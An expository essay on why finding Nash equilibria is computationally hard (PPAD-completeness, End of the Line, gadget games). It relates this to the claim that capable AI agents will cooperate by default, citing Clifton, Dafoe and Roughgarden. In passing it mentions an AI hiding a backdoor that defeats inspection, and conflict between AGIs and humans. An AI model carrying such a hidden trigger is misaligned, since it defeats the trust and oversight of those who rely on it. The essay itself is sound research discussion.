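# Computational hardness of equilibrium finding as a limit on rational cooperation

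## The argument that capable agents will cooperate, and the terms needed to test it

In game theory, an equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Economists, political scientists and biologists use equilibria to predict how agents behave when the result for each depends on what the others do. Computer scientists study how much work it takes to find one. Under widely believed mathematical assumptions, they have shown that for many kinds of games, no method finds an equilibrium in reasonable time in every large game. Finding an equilibrium that is also good for the players can be even harder.

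These results bear on the default-cooperation argument, the claim that sufficiently capable AI agents will reach mutually beneficial outcomes without any special effort to make them cooperative. People who make this argument usually assume that such agents can find a good equilibrium and play it, which depends partly on how hard that equilibrium is to compute.

### Why capable agents might cooperate by default

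The argument that capable agents will cooperate starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides value, so there is usually a settlement that both would have preferred to fighting. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, takes an example from the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries want a territory that is worth *d* to each of them and that they cannot divide. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and war would do each side damage worth *c*. The expected value of fighting is *pd* − *c* for the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* for the second. If both instead trust the same war simulator and let a single draw from it award the territory, the expected values become *pd* and (1 − *p*)*d*. With *d* = 100, *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 20, a real war gives them 40 and 20,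 and the simulated one gives them 60 and 40.

The general form of this reasoning is the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase. If rights are clear and there are no transaction costs, the parties keep making deals until no remaining deal would benefit them all. Human bargaining has such costs, partly because people hide what they know and break promises. The hope is that very capable AI agents could remove these obstacles. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* lists some ways that artificial general intelligences (AGIs, systems with at least broadly human abilities) might do so. They could let a counterpart inspect copies of themselves, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

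A 2010 theorem by Kalai and colleagues, which Clifton cites, also supports this hope. It applies to games in which everyone knows the payoffs. Call an outcome efficient if no alternative is better for everyone. If the agents can make conditional commitments ("I will do this if you do that") and can randomise jointly, then for any efficient outcome that gives each agent more than it could guarantee itself alone, some equilibrium produces that outcome. This guarantee fails when agents have private information, but Clifton adds that an efficient equilibrium again exists if they can disclose what they know on condition that the other side commits to a particular agreement.

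The strongest form of the argument is that a capable agent will notice when it and others are about to do something that leaves them all worse off than they need to be. It will propose the better alternative, and nobody will have a reason to refuse. If lack of trust is the obstacle, capable agents will build mechanisms that make trust unnecessary. More capable agents will therefore waste less.

Allan Dafoe, who helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls this view the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". In an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that under this hypothesis, cooperative competence will "scale to sort of infinity" as AI advances. The host, Rob Wiblin, challenged him with a milder version, in which cooperative skill is useful for nearly any goal, so developers will produce it while making useful systems, and a very intelligent system could presumably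 work out how to avoid conflict much as thoughtful people do. Dafoe agreed that some cooperative skill will arrive as a by-product. He did not endorse the stronger hypothesis, but he thought it important to settle because, if it were true, people could concentrate on making AGI safe and leave the world's coordination problems to AGI.

Dafoe's doubts were mostly about whether AIs could understand one another. Humans share a biology and much of a culture, and their goals fall within a fairly narrow range. An AI might have goals that no counterpart would guess, or might accept all-or-nothing gambles that most people refuse. It might also contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that reverses its behaviour, in which case even open inspection of its internals would not establish trust. But Dafoe found an idea of Carl Shulman's compelling, in which two AIs jointly build a third, each verifying that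 it is not secretly biased, and hand their decisions over to it.

Others have examined more systematically where the argument for cooperation could fail. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) sets out conditions under which research on preventing conflict between AGIs would be worth doing. In his own essay, Clifton argues that capability alone may not prevent costly conflict, which he traces to three main causes: private information that agents cannot or will not reveal, inability to commit to a settlement, and failure to coordinate on the same peaceful outcome. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same bargaining model to conflict between AI and humans, and finds that failures of information and commitment are especially likely in that case.

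Clifton's causes omit the inability to work out which equilibrium to play. His taxonomy covers agents that maximise expected utility, which are assumed to have already done whatever computing is needed to pick the best action. The computational limits he discusses concern disclosure. A civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many factors that a rival could learn it only by running simulations that take a lot of computation. The 2010 theorem leaves the same gap, because it guarantees that a good equilibrium exists but gives no procedure for finding it.

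### Four steps

It helps to take the argument apart, because computation enters at some points and not at others. It needs all of the following:

1. *Existence.* Some available outcome is better for every agent than what they would otherwise get.
2. *Finding.* The agents can work out what that outcome is and which strategies lead to it.
3. *Selection.* Where several such outcomes exist, the agents settle on the same one.
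4. *Sustaining.* Once they have settled, each agent does best to keep to its part.

It is usually easy to grant that agents have common interests. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) cites a catalogue of the simplest games, in which two players have two actions each. There are 144 distinct games of this kind if one records only how each player ranks the four outcomes, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. Pure conflict is rarer still with more players, since a third player typically gives some pair a reason to team up. These common interests depend only on the payoffs, so they exist whether or not anyone has computed anything.

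Most of the computation lies in finding an equilibrium. Dafoe and colleagues observe that moving to a cooperative equilibrium is often harder than maintaining one, because agents have no experience of the new arrangement to learn from and must "jointly imagine or stumble towards" it. They also remark that "the strategy space for most games is computationally intractable". Intractability is the right concern, but they raise it only in passing, when discussing how hard it is to infer a strategy from behaviour, and they offer no proof there.

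Agents need computation, and usually communication, to select an equilibrium. Two agents that each compute an equilibrium by their own method may find different ones, and if each plays its part of the one it found, the resulting combination of strategies may not be an equilibrium. Communication helps when the agents' interests agree, but when their interests conflict, each has a reason to push for the equilibrium it prefers. Clifton's agenda describes the danger of a commitment race, in which each agent hurries to bind itself to its own terms before the other does.

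Sustaining cooperation seems to require less computation than working out an arrangement, since the agents already know what they are supposed to do. Each must still predict how the others would respond if it broke the arrangement, and be able to respond if they did. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is not an equilibrium because each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. If the players meet indefinitely and care enough about the future, the threat of retaliation can make cooperation an equilibrium. But someone has to compute that threat, which can itself be a hard problem in a complicated game.

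### Games and equilibria

A game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A player may choose a single action (a pure strategy) or choose among actions at random with fixed probabilities (a mixed strategy). Welfare is the sum of the players' payoffs, which is the usual measure of a good outcome in this literature, though one could instead use, for example, the payoff of the player who does worst.

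Chicken shows most of what is needed. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or drive on. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Column yields | Column drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row drives on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of independent strategies, possibly randomised, from which no player gains by changing alone. Chicken has two in pure strategies, and in each, one driver yields while the other drives on. Suppose Row yields and Column drives on. Row gets 2 and would get 0 by driving on, while Column gets 7 and would get 6 by yielding. Both yielding has the highest welfare in the table, 12, but it is not an equilibrium because either driver could get 7 by driving on.

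The game also has a mixed equilibrium. Suppose Column yields with probability *q*. Yielding then gives Row 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*), and driving on gives 7*q*. Row is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which happens at *q* = 2/3. By symmetry, Row also yields with probability 2/3. Each player's expected payoff is 14/3, about 4.67. Unlike the pure equilibria, this one treats the players alike, but it also leads to a crash one time in nine.

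A *correlated equilibrium* lets players use a shared signal, such as a traffic light. It is a probability distribution over combinations of actions such that each player does best to follow its own recommended action, which is the only one it hears. One example puts probability 1/3 on each cell of the table except the crash. If Row hears "drive on", it knows that Column has heard "yield", so obeying gives 7 and disobeying gives 6. If Row hears "yield", Column is equally likely to have heard either instruction, so obeying gives (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and disobeying gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Row therefore obeys, and by symmetry so does Column. Each player's expected payoff is (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, and they never crash.

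Welfare is now 10, against 9 in the pure equilibria and about 9.33 in the mixed one. A better signal tells both drivers to yield with probability 1/2 and selects each of the two outcomes where only one driver yields with probability 1/4. A driver told to yield is then indifferent between obeying and not, and each driver's expected payoff is 5.25. No correlated equilibrium of this game gives the two drivers a higher average payoff, but they would get 6 each if they could bind themselves to yield.

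Two weaker kinds of equilibrium will also matter. In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, no player gains by committing to one fixed action before seeing its recommendation, though it might gain by disobeying the recommendation after seeing it. In an *approximate equilibrium*, or ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing its strategy alone, once payoffs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the Chicken payoffs are divided by 7, both players yielding is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 1/7, because driving on would gain a player only one point before rescaling. Agents that ignore gains that small can therefore reach the best outcome in the table. How much an approximation helps depends on how large an ε one accepts.

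Chicken can be solved by hand, but larger games are harder to solve, and a game's size depends on how it is written down. A *table game* lists every payoff. With two players and 100 actions each, the list has 20,000 entries. With 30 players and only two actions each, it has about 32 billion, because every additional player doubles the number of combinations. A *succinct game* gives a short rule for calculating any payoff. For example, a city map that gives the delay on each road for each number of cars defines a game between thousands of drivers, whose full table would be too large to write out. Most large real-world interactions have a description more like the map than the table.

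### What makes a problem hard

*Computing Equilibria* (Roughgarden, 2009) opens with two tasks. The first is to match 1,000 new doctors with 1,000 hospitals so that no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. The second is to pick fifteen people from a staff of 150, no two of whom dislike each other, or show that no such group exists. The first task has vastly more candidate answers, but a simple procedure solves it quickly. For the second, nobody knows a general method much better than searching through the possible groups, and there are more than 10¹⁵ of them.

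Theorists consider an algorithm efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps it takes on an input of size *n* is at most a constant times a fixed power of *n*. For *n* = 1,000, an algorithm that takes *n*² steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰¹. *Quasi-polynomial* running times, in which *n* is raised to a power of log *n*, fall between polynomial and exponential ones. The simplest, *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*, is about 10³⁰ steps for the same input size.

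Faster machines do not help much when an algorithm takes exponential time. Roughgarden points out that doubling a computer's speed lets an *n*² algorithm handle inputs about 1.4 times as large in the same time, while a 2ⁿ algorithm can handle inputs only one unit larger. On a machine a million times faster, the 2ⁿ algorithm could handle inputs about twenty units larger.

For most problems that look hard, nobody can prove that no fast algorithm exists, so theorists compare problems with one another. A *reduction* from problem A to problem B is an efficient way to turn any instance of A into an instance of B, and to turn a solution of that B instance back into a solution of the original. Anyone with a fast method for B then has a fast method for A, so B is at least as hard as A. To show that a question about equilibria is hard, theorists start from a problem already believed hard and translate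 it into a game, not the reverse.

Researchers usually measure a problem's hardness against NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The committee problem is in NP because one can check a list of fifteen names by looking at each pair. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The general form of the committee problem is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for thousands of other problems for which people have failed to find one. Most researchers take that failure as strong evidence that no fast algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it.

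The gap between checking a solution and finding one matters for equilibria. An agent given a proposed Nash equilibrium of a table game can check it quickly by computing each player's expected payoff and comparing it with what that player would get from each single action. Randomised deviations need no separate check, because their payoffs are averages of the payoffs from single actions. To classify the difficulty of finding an equilibrium, theorists use PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. NP-hardness does not quite fit this task, because John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium.

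How hard it is to find an equilibrium also depends on the type of game. Dafoe and colleagues note that two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, have a polynomial-time solution, but leave the players nothing to cooperate on. A game of pure common interest is also easy when its payoffs are listed in a table, because the players can read through the table and pick the best cell. Games that combine shared and opposed interests, as Chicken does, have no such general shortcut for finding a Nash equilibrium. In a succinct game, even reading through the table may take exponential time.

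Almost all of these results concern the *worst case*. A problem is hard in this sense if no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of it. Many instances may still be easy, perhaps including nearly all of those that arise in practice.

### Why it matters whether an equilibrium can be computed

Computational hardness matters to game theorists as well as computer scientists. Roughgarden argues that if players have limited powers of reasoning, an equilibrium is a credible prediction only if they can compute it with reasonable effort. Perhaps players can reach equilibria without computing them, as planets follow their orbits without solving equations. But if no process can reach an equilibrium in the time available, the prediction that players will reach it is doubtful, even with a proof that the equilibrium exists.

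The reply also applies to agents that do not deliberately calculate an equilibrium. Suppose that a crowd of traders, or a population of learning programs, reliably settled into equilibrium quickly. A computer that imitated each of them step by step would then find the equilibrium quickly too, so the problem would not be hard. A hardness result, if its assumptions are right, therefore counts against quick convergence by haggling, trial and error or evolution as much as against quick calculation by a single mind. This inference requires that a computer can imitate each participant with a moderate amount of computation, which is a reasonable assumption for AI systems.

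*Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) makes the corresponding point about welfare. It argues that the efficiency of the socially best allocation is irrelevant to real societies if computing that allocation would take exponential time or astronomical amounts of communication. The paper also mentions a long tradition in economics which holds that decentralised markets reach efficient allocations that no central planner could compute. That view is hard to reconcile with the imitation argument, because a planner with the same information could simulate the market. Where markets do better than planners, the more likely reason is that the information is scattered among millions of people and never reaches the planner.

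Clifton notes that agents who each maximise expected utility given their beliefs need not be playing a Nash equilibrium, because their beliefs about each other's strategies may be wrong. The argument that capable agents will cooperate by default therefore requires reasoning, communication or long experience to correct those beliefs while the better outcome is still available.

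## Why computing a Nash equilibrium is hard

To settle on a good equilibrium, agents must first be able to reach one. Nash's 1950 proof that every finite game has an equilibrium does not show how to find it efficiently. Over the next half century researchers proposed several algorithms, but each either takes exponential time on some games or has a running time that nobody could bound. A series of papers in 2005 and 2006 gave a reason for this by showing that finding an equilibrium is at least as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD, the hardest of which have no known fast algorithm. The result holds even for two-player games whose payoffs are all listed in a table.

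### Why NP-hardness is the wrong measure

Proofs of NP-hardness often start from satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true, or reporting that there are none. Much of SAT's difficulty comes from the possibility that no such values exist, whereas every finite game has a Nash equilibrium.

*The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) gives an argument by Nimrod Megiddo that finding an equilibrium is very unlikely to be NP-hard. A reduction from SAT would consist of two fast procedures. One would turn any formula into a game, and the other would turn any equilibrium of that game into either satisfying values or the answer "none exist". Even if the formula is unsatisfiable, its game has an equilibrium. Anyone shown that equilibrium could check it, apply the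 second procedure, and get the answer "none exist", so the equilibrium would be a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable.

Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof of this kind, which would mean that NP = co-NP. Theorists consider that almost as unlikely as P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

Megiddo's argument applies only to problems whose solutions always exist and are easy to check. It doesn't apply to finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, which is NP-hard. A shortest tour always exists, but nobody knows a quick way to check that a proposed tour is the shortest. The argument also doesn't apply to finding an equilibrium with some further property, such as the highest welfare, and that problem is NP-hard too.

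### PPAD and End of the Line

Theorists call a search problem *total* if every instance has a solution. Finding a Nash equilibrium is one example, and factoring whole numbers is another. In the early 1990s Christos Papadimitriou proposed classifying total problems by the argument that proves a solution exists. The class PPAD is based on an argument about directed graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by arrows. If each node in a finite graph has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, the graph consists of separate paths and cycles. A node with an arrow out but none in starts a path, and that path must end somewhere.

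*End of the Line* turns this observation into a search problem. The nodes are the 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits. Two circuits, which are fixed networks of logic gates, describe the arrows. Given a node, the successor circuit returns the proposed next node and the predecessor circuit returns the proposed previous one. An arrow from *v* to *w* exists only if *v*'s proposed successor is *w* and *w*'s proposed predecessor is *v*. The all-zeros string is known to start a path, and the task is to find any other node that starts or ends one.

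Here is an instance with *n* = 3:

| Node | Proposed successor | Proposed predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 101 | none |
| 001 | 100 | 100 |
| 010 | 111 | none |
| 011 | 110 | 101 |
| 100 | 001 | 001 |
| 101 | 011 | 000 |
| 110 | 001 | 011 |
| 111 | none | 010 |

The path from 000 runs to 101, then 011, then 110. The successor circuit outputs 001 as the next node, but the predecessor of 001 is 100, so there is no arrow from 110 to 001. The path therefore ends at 110, which is a solution. 010 and 111 are also solutions because they are the two ends of a separate path. The remaining nodes, 001 and 100, form a cycle, which has no ends.

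With eight nodes, one can read the table. With *n* = 100 there are about 10³⁰ nodes, yet a few thousand gates may be enough to describe all the arrows. Evaluating a circuit at one node is almost instant, but the path from the start may pass through a large share of the graph. A computer that followed a billion arrows a second could need some 40 trillion years. Roughgarden (2017) shows in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* that an algorithm that could only query the circuits, without looking inside them, would have to query a constant fraction of the nodes in the worst case.

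PPAD is the class of all search problems that reduce to End of the Line. A problem is *PPAD-complete* if it is in PPAD and End of the Line also reduces to it. Proving that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete therefore requires two reductions, one from finding an equilibrium to End of the Line and one in the opposite direction.

### From a game to a path

For two players, the first translation comes from an algorithm that Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published in 1964. An action has a label if its owner never plays it or if it is a best reply to what the other player is doing. At a Nash equilibrium every action has a label, because players use only best replies. The algorithm picks one action that is allowed to lack a label and moves between points where every other action has one.

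In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails. Row wins if the sides match, and Column wins if they differ. Let Row's heads be the action that may lose its label.

1. The algorithm starts from an artificial point at which neither player plays anything. Every action is unused, so every action has a label.
2. It brings in Row's heads and then Column's best reply, tails. Row's heads now loses, so it has no label. Row's tails has two, because it is unused and is also the best reply to Column's tails.
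3. Row shifts probability from heads to tails until Column no longer cares which side to show, which happens at one half. Column's heads now has two labels, as an unused action and as a best reply.
4. Column shifts probability from tails to heads until Row no longer cares either, again at one half. Row's heads is a best reply once more, every action has a label, and the algorithm has found the equilibrium.

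At each point along the way, exactly one action has two labels. Removing one label leads forward and removing the other leads back, so the point has exactly two neighbours. A point where every action has a label has only one neighbour. The points therefore form paths and cycles. The artificial point is a known end, and every other end is an equilibrium. This holds for games without certain exact ties. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) describes how to compute each point's neighbours in polynomial time and how the sign of a determinant gives every path a direction. This completes the translation into End of the Line.

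A small game can produce a very large graph. If each player has *n* actions, the table has only 2*n*² payoffs, but each point in the graph corresponds to a different set of used and best-reply actions, and the number of such sets can grow exponentially with *n*.

The path can also be exponentially long, as Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel showed for the Lemke–Howson algorithm on certain two-player games. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) describes the algorithm in a way that makes this less surprising. The algorithm can be viewed as adding a bonus to one player's payoff for a particular action, large enough that the player always takes it, which makes the game trivial to solve. It then gradually reduces the bonus and tracks the equilibrium as it moves. Sometimes the bonus has to rise again before it can fall further, so the route to zero may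 be very indirect.

There is also no general shortcut to the equilibrium at the end of that route. Goldberg reports that finding it is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. End of the Line is easier in this respect because it accepts any end, including the ends of other paths.

A long path shows only that one algorithm is slow. The simplex method for linear programming also takes exponentially many steps on some inputs, yet in 1979 Leonid Khachiyan showed that a different method solves every linear program in polynomial time. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, recall that this history encouraged hopes of a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player games. Ruling out such an algorithm, even conditionally, requires the translation from paths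 into games.

With three or more players, equilibrium probabilities can be irrational numbers, so the task becomes finding an ε-equilibrium. In these games, the translation into a path uses Nash's proof, which relies on Brouwer's theorem. The theorem says that any continuous function from a solid cube to itself has a fixed point, meaning a point that the function leaves where it was. Nash's function takes everyone's mixed strategies and shifts each dissatisfied player towards better actions, so its fixed points are exactly the equilibria.

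One can also find an approximate fixed point by following a path. In two dimensions, the method divides a square into tiny triangles and gives each corner one of three colours according to the direction in which the function moves it. If a triangle's corners all have different colours, the function moves nearby points in conflicting directions. Since the function does not change too fast, it must barely move these points, so they are approximate fixed points.

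We can find such a triangle by treating each side with one red and one yellow corner as a door. The colouring can be arranged so that the square has only one door from outside. A triangle with a door has a second one unless its third corner has the third colour. Someone who enters the square and keeps walking through new doors therefore cannot leave or go round in a loop, and must end up in a three-coloured triangle. The number of triangles grows exponentially with the number of digits of precision required.

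### From a path back to a game

The hardness proof shows how to turn any instance of End of the Line into a game, so that an end of a path can be computed quickly from any equilibrium of the game. The instance is converted first into a continuous function, then into an arithmetic circuit, then into a game with many players, and finally into a game with few.

The first task is to draw the graph inside a cube and define a function whose approximate fixed points lie only at ends of paths. In a two-dimensional version, which is easier to picture, Kontogiannis and colleagues use three directions of movement: (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, −1). An equal blend of all three is zero, but no blend of only two is. Each path is drawn as a thin line. Points on the line get one direction, points just to its left get another, and the background gets the third. The construction blends the directions smoothly where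 these regions meet. Along the line, only two directions meet at any spot, so every point moves. At an end of the line, all three meet, and some point there stays still. The construction treats the known start specially so that it creates no fixed point.

Lines drawn on a flat surface may cross, and a crossing could bring all three directions together in the wrong place. Daskalakis and colleagues avoid this by working in three dimensions, with four directions. Chen and Deng later handled crossings in the plane by reconnecting the four pieces of line at each crossing so that the two paths swap continuations without touching. This can change which start belongs to which end, but it creates no new ends, and any end is a valid solution.

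A computer can evaluate this function at any point using a modest number of simple operations, such as adding, multiplying and comparing numbers. These operations can be represented as a circuit in which each gate performs one operation and passes the result on.

*The gates.* The central idea of the proof is that a small game can do arithmetic. Each player has two actions, "stop" and "go", and represents a number between 0 and 1 by the probability of choosing "go". To multiply two numbers, take players *x* and *y*, who represent the inputs *X* and *Y*, a player *z*, who is to represent the product, and a mediator *w*. The payoffs are as follows:

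- If *w* stops, *w* gets 1 when *x* and *y* both go, and 0 otherwise. The expected payoff is *XY*.
- If *w* goes, *w* gets 1 when *z* goes, and 0 otherwise. The expected payoff is *Z*, the probability that *z* goes.
- Player *z* gets 1 for choosing the opposite action to *w*, and 0 for choosing the same one.

Suppose *Z* were greater than *XY* in an equilibrium. Then *w* would strictly prefer to go. Since *z* wants to do the opposite, *z* would always stop, making *Z* = 0, which cannot be greater than *XY*. If *Z* were instead less than *XY*, *w* would always stop and *z* would always go, making *Z* = 1, which cannot be less than *XY*. So *Z* must equal *XY*.

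With *X* = 0.6 and *Y* = 0.5, for example, *z* goes with probability 0.3. Player *w* is then indifferent and goes half the time, which leaves *z* indifferent too. The payoffs of *x* and *y* within the gate do not depend on *w* or *z*, so the gate does not change its inputs.

The gate still works approximately if the players tolerate small losses. Suppose each player may use any action whose payoff is within ε of the best, for some ε below 1. If *Z* exceeded *XY* by more than ε, *w* would still have to go, *z* would still have to stop, and the same contradiction would follow. *Z* must therefore be within ε of *XY*.

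Changing the payoffs changes the operation. If stopping earns *w* an expected *X* + *Y* instead of *XY*, the output is the sum, as long as the sum is at most 1. If stopping earns an expected half of *X*, the output is half of *X*.

Comparison is harder to implement. A game can output 1 when *X* is greater than *Y* and 0 when it is smaller, but the output can be anything when the two are equal. No choice of payoffs can fix this. Suppose a gate always output 1 for inputs up to one half and 0 for larger ones, and its output were connected to its own input. An input of 0 would produce 1 and an input of 1 would produce 0, so no value would be consistent and the game would have no equilibrium, contradicting Nash's theorem. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore evaluate the function at many nearby points and average the results, so that the few faulty comparisons cause only a small error.

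In the finished game, three players represent the coordinates of a point in the cube, and the gates compute where the function sends it. Further payoffs make the three players match that result. In any equilibrium, the point and its image must then agree up to the error, so the players have found an approximate fixed point and hence an end of a path.

This game has one or more players for every gate. Its payoff table would be exponentially large, which would make the reduction useless. But each player's payoff depends on only a few others, so three new players, which Daskalakis and colleagues call lawyers, can act for all the old ones. Each lawyer represents a group of old players, chosen so that no two in the group interact or affect the same third player. A lawyer with *m* clients has 2*m* actions, a "stop" and a "go" for each client. If a lawyer puts probability 0.07 on a client's "go"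 and 0.03 on the same client's "stop", this represents the client playing "go" with probability 0.7.

A lawyer might neglect clients who bring in little. To prevent this, the lawyers also play a high-stakes side game similar to rock–paper–scissors. In Goldberg's two-player version, Column pays Row a large amount *M* if both choose actions from the same numbered pair, and otherwise nothing changes hands. Row tries to match Column's choice and Column tries to avoid Row's, so both must spread their probability evenly over the pairs. The side game leaves them free to divide the probability within each pair. Much smaller payoffs influence that division and carry out the arithmetic.

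### From four players to two

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou first proved PPAD-completeness for games with four players. Chen and Deng, and separately Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, soon reduced the number to three. Many people expected that the result would not extend to two players, for two reasons. Every two-player game whose payoffs are fractions has an equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions, but a three-player game may not. The earlier proofs also relied on having each player act on behalf of many players in a larger game, and this step did not carry over to two players.

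A few months later, Chen and Deng proved the result for two players. The key observation was that the proof needs only sums, comparisons and multiplication by constants, not the product of two computed numbers. In the multiplication gate above, *w*'s payoff depends on whether *x* and *y* both go at once. If one lawyer represented both, that lawyer could take only one client's action at a time, so the combination would never occur. In a sum, *x* and *y* contribute separately, so one lawyer can represent both, and two lawyers are enough for the whole game.

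These theorems covered exact equilibria and ε-equilibria in which ε is exponentially small. Chen, Deng and Teng showed that the problem is hard even without such extreme precision. For any constant *c* > 0, finding an ε-equilibrium with ε = 1/*n*ᶜ is PPAD-complete in two-player games with *n* actions each. The earlier proofs placed exponentially many nodes in a three-dimensional cube, so their positions needed many digits. The new proof lets the number of dimensions grow with the size of the problem and divides each side of the cube into only a constant number of cells. The cube still has room for exponentially many nodes, but coarse coordinates are enough to tell them apart.

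If PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution, the theorem rules out any algorithm that finds an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in both *n* and 1/ε, where greater precision would take only moderately more time. Setting ε = 1/*n*ᶜ would make such an algorithm a polynomial-time method for a PPAD-complete problem. The theorem does not cover an ε that stays fixed as games grow, for which a quasi-polynomial algorithm exists.

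Simple payoffs do not make the problem much easier. According to Goldberg, it remains PPAD-complete in two-player games when every payoff is 0 or 1, and also when each row and column has at most ten nonzero payoffs.

Agents may also want an equilibrium that persists after a small mistake, which may be even harder to find. In a two-player game without special ties, every equilibrium has an *index* of +1 or −1, and the indices add up to +1. In Chicken, the two pure equilibria have index +1 and the mixed one has index −1. Under a broad family of processes for adjusting strategies, an isolated equilibrium can be stable only if its index is +1. Kontogiannis and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium of index +1 is complete for PPADS, the version of PPAD in which only nodes where a path ends count as solutions. In the eight-node example, 110 and 111 would still count, but 010 would not. PPADS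 contains all of PPAD, and nobody knows whether it is larger.

### Why two-player zero-sum games are easier

Two-player zero-sum games escape all this because each player can work out a strategy without predicting the other's. Write *A*ᵢⱼ for Row's payoff when Row picks row *i* and Column picks column *j*, and let *x*ᵢ be the probability that Row gives to row *i*. Row can look for the largest payoff *v* that it can guarantee:

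maximise *v*, subject to *v* ≤ Σᵢ *A*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ for every column *j*.

This is a linear program, since it maximizes a linear expression under linear constraints, and algorithms solve such programs in polynomial time. Column solves a corresponding program to find the lowest payoff to which it can hold Row. John von Neumann's minimax theorem states that the two values are equal. Row cannot get more than *v* against Column's strategy, and Column cannot hold Row to less than *v* against Row's, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Any solution of Row's program forms an equilibrium with any solution of Column's, so the players do not need to agree on which equilibrium to play.

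The same method gives the wrong answer in Chicken. The most Row can guarantee itself is 2, by yielding, and the same is true of Column. But if both yield, each would gain by driving on, so this is not an equilibrium. The method assumes that each player wants to minimise the other's payoff, which is true in a zero-sum game but not in a game like Chicken, where the players' interests only partly conflict.

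The algebra shows where linear programming breaks down. Let *B*ᵢⱼ be Column's payoffs and *y*ⱼ Column's probabilities. Strategies *x* and *y* form a Nash equilibrium, with payoffs *v* for Row and *w* for Column, exactly when:

- Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ*y*ⱼ ≤ *v* for every row *i*, so no row gives Row more than *v*;
- Σᵢ *B*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ ≤ *w* for every column *j*, so no column gives Column more than *w*;
- *v* + *w* = Σᵢⱼ (*A*ᵢⱼ + *B*ᵢⱼ)*x*ᵢ*y*ⱼ, so the players actually receive these payoffs.

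The inequalities are linear, but the final condition multiplies Row's unknown probabilities by Column's. In a zero-sum game *A*ᵢⱼ + *B*ᵢⱼ is always 0, so the products disappear and the condition becomes *v* + *w* = 0. In other games the products generally remain, and linear programming cannot handle them.

Linear programming could still find the probabilities if the players knew which actions each of them uses with positive probability. The hard part is choosing those sets of actions. If each player has 50 actions, each has about 10¹⁵ possible sets, which makes about 10³⁰ pairs.

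The exception is also limited to zero-sum games with two players. Roughgarden points out that any two-player game becomes zero-sum if one adds a third player who makes no choices and whose payoff cancels the sum of the other two. Three-player zero-sum games are therefore at least as hard to solve as general two-player games.

### What PPAD-completeness establishes

PPAD-completeness means that finding Nash equilibria in two-player table games and solving End of the Line are equally hard, up to polynomial factors. A polynomial-time algorithm for either would give one for every problem in PPAD, including a general form of finding approximate fixed points. If no such algorithm exists, then by the imitation argument, no bargaining or learning process that a computer can simulate efficiently will quickly reach an equilibrium in every game.

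The theorem does not prove that PPAD problems are hard. If P = NP, they are all easy, and they might be easy even if P and NP differ. Goldberg accepts the criticism that PPAD-completeness is therefore weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, and adds that researchers knew of only a handful of PPAD-complete problems when he wrote, compared with thousands of NP-complete ones. The case for hardness rests on decades of failed attempts to find fast algorithms and, more recently, on cryptographic assumptions.

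PPAD-completeness is also a worst-case result, and the games in the proof are unusual. In the two-player construction, the large payments *M* only pass between the players, and the payoffs that encode the arithmetic are small in comparison. Total welfare therefore varies little between outcomes, so the players have little to gain by cooperating. However, games with hard-to-find equilibria can also offer large gains from cooperation. Adding to each player's payoff an amount that depends only on what the other player does leaves best replies, and therefore the equilibria, unchanged, but it can make some outcomes far better for both players than others.

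The theorem applies to players who choose their strategies independently, so this hardness may not prevent players with other options from getting those gains. Two agents who could sign a binding contract would not need an equilibrium of the original game, because they could search the payoff table for an outcome they both prefer and commit to it.

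## Approximate equilibria: the computing and communication they need

One objection to these hardness results is that agents do not need an exact equilibrium. Someone who could gain only a thousandth of the stakes by switching strategies will probably not bother, especially if switching takes effort. Agents could settle for an ε-equilibrium with a small fixed ε, such as 0.01. The PPAD-completeness theorem for two-player table games does not cover this case.

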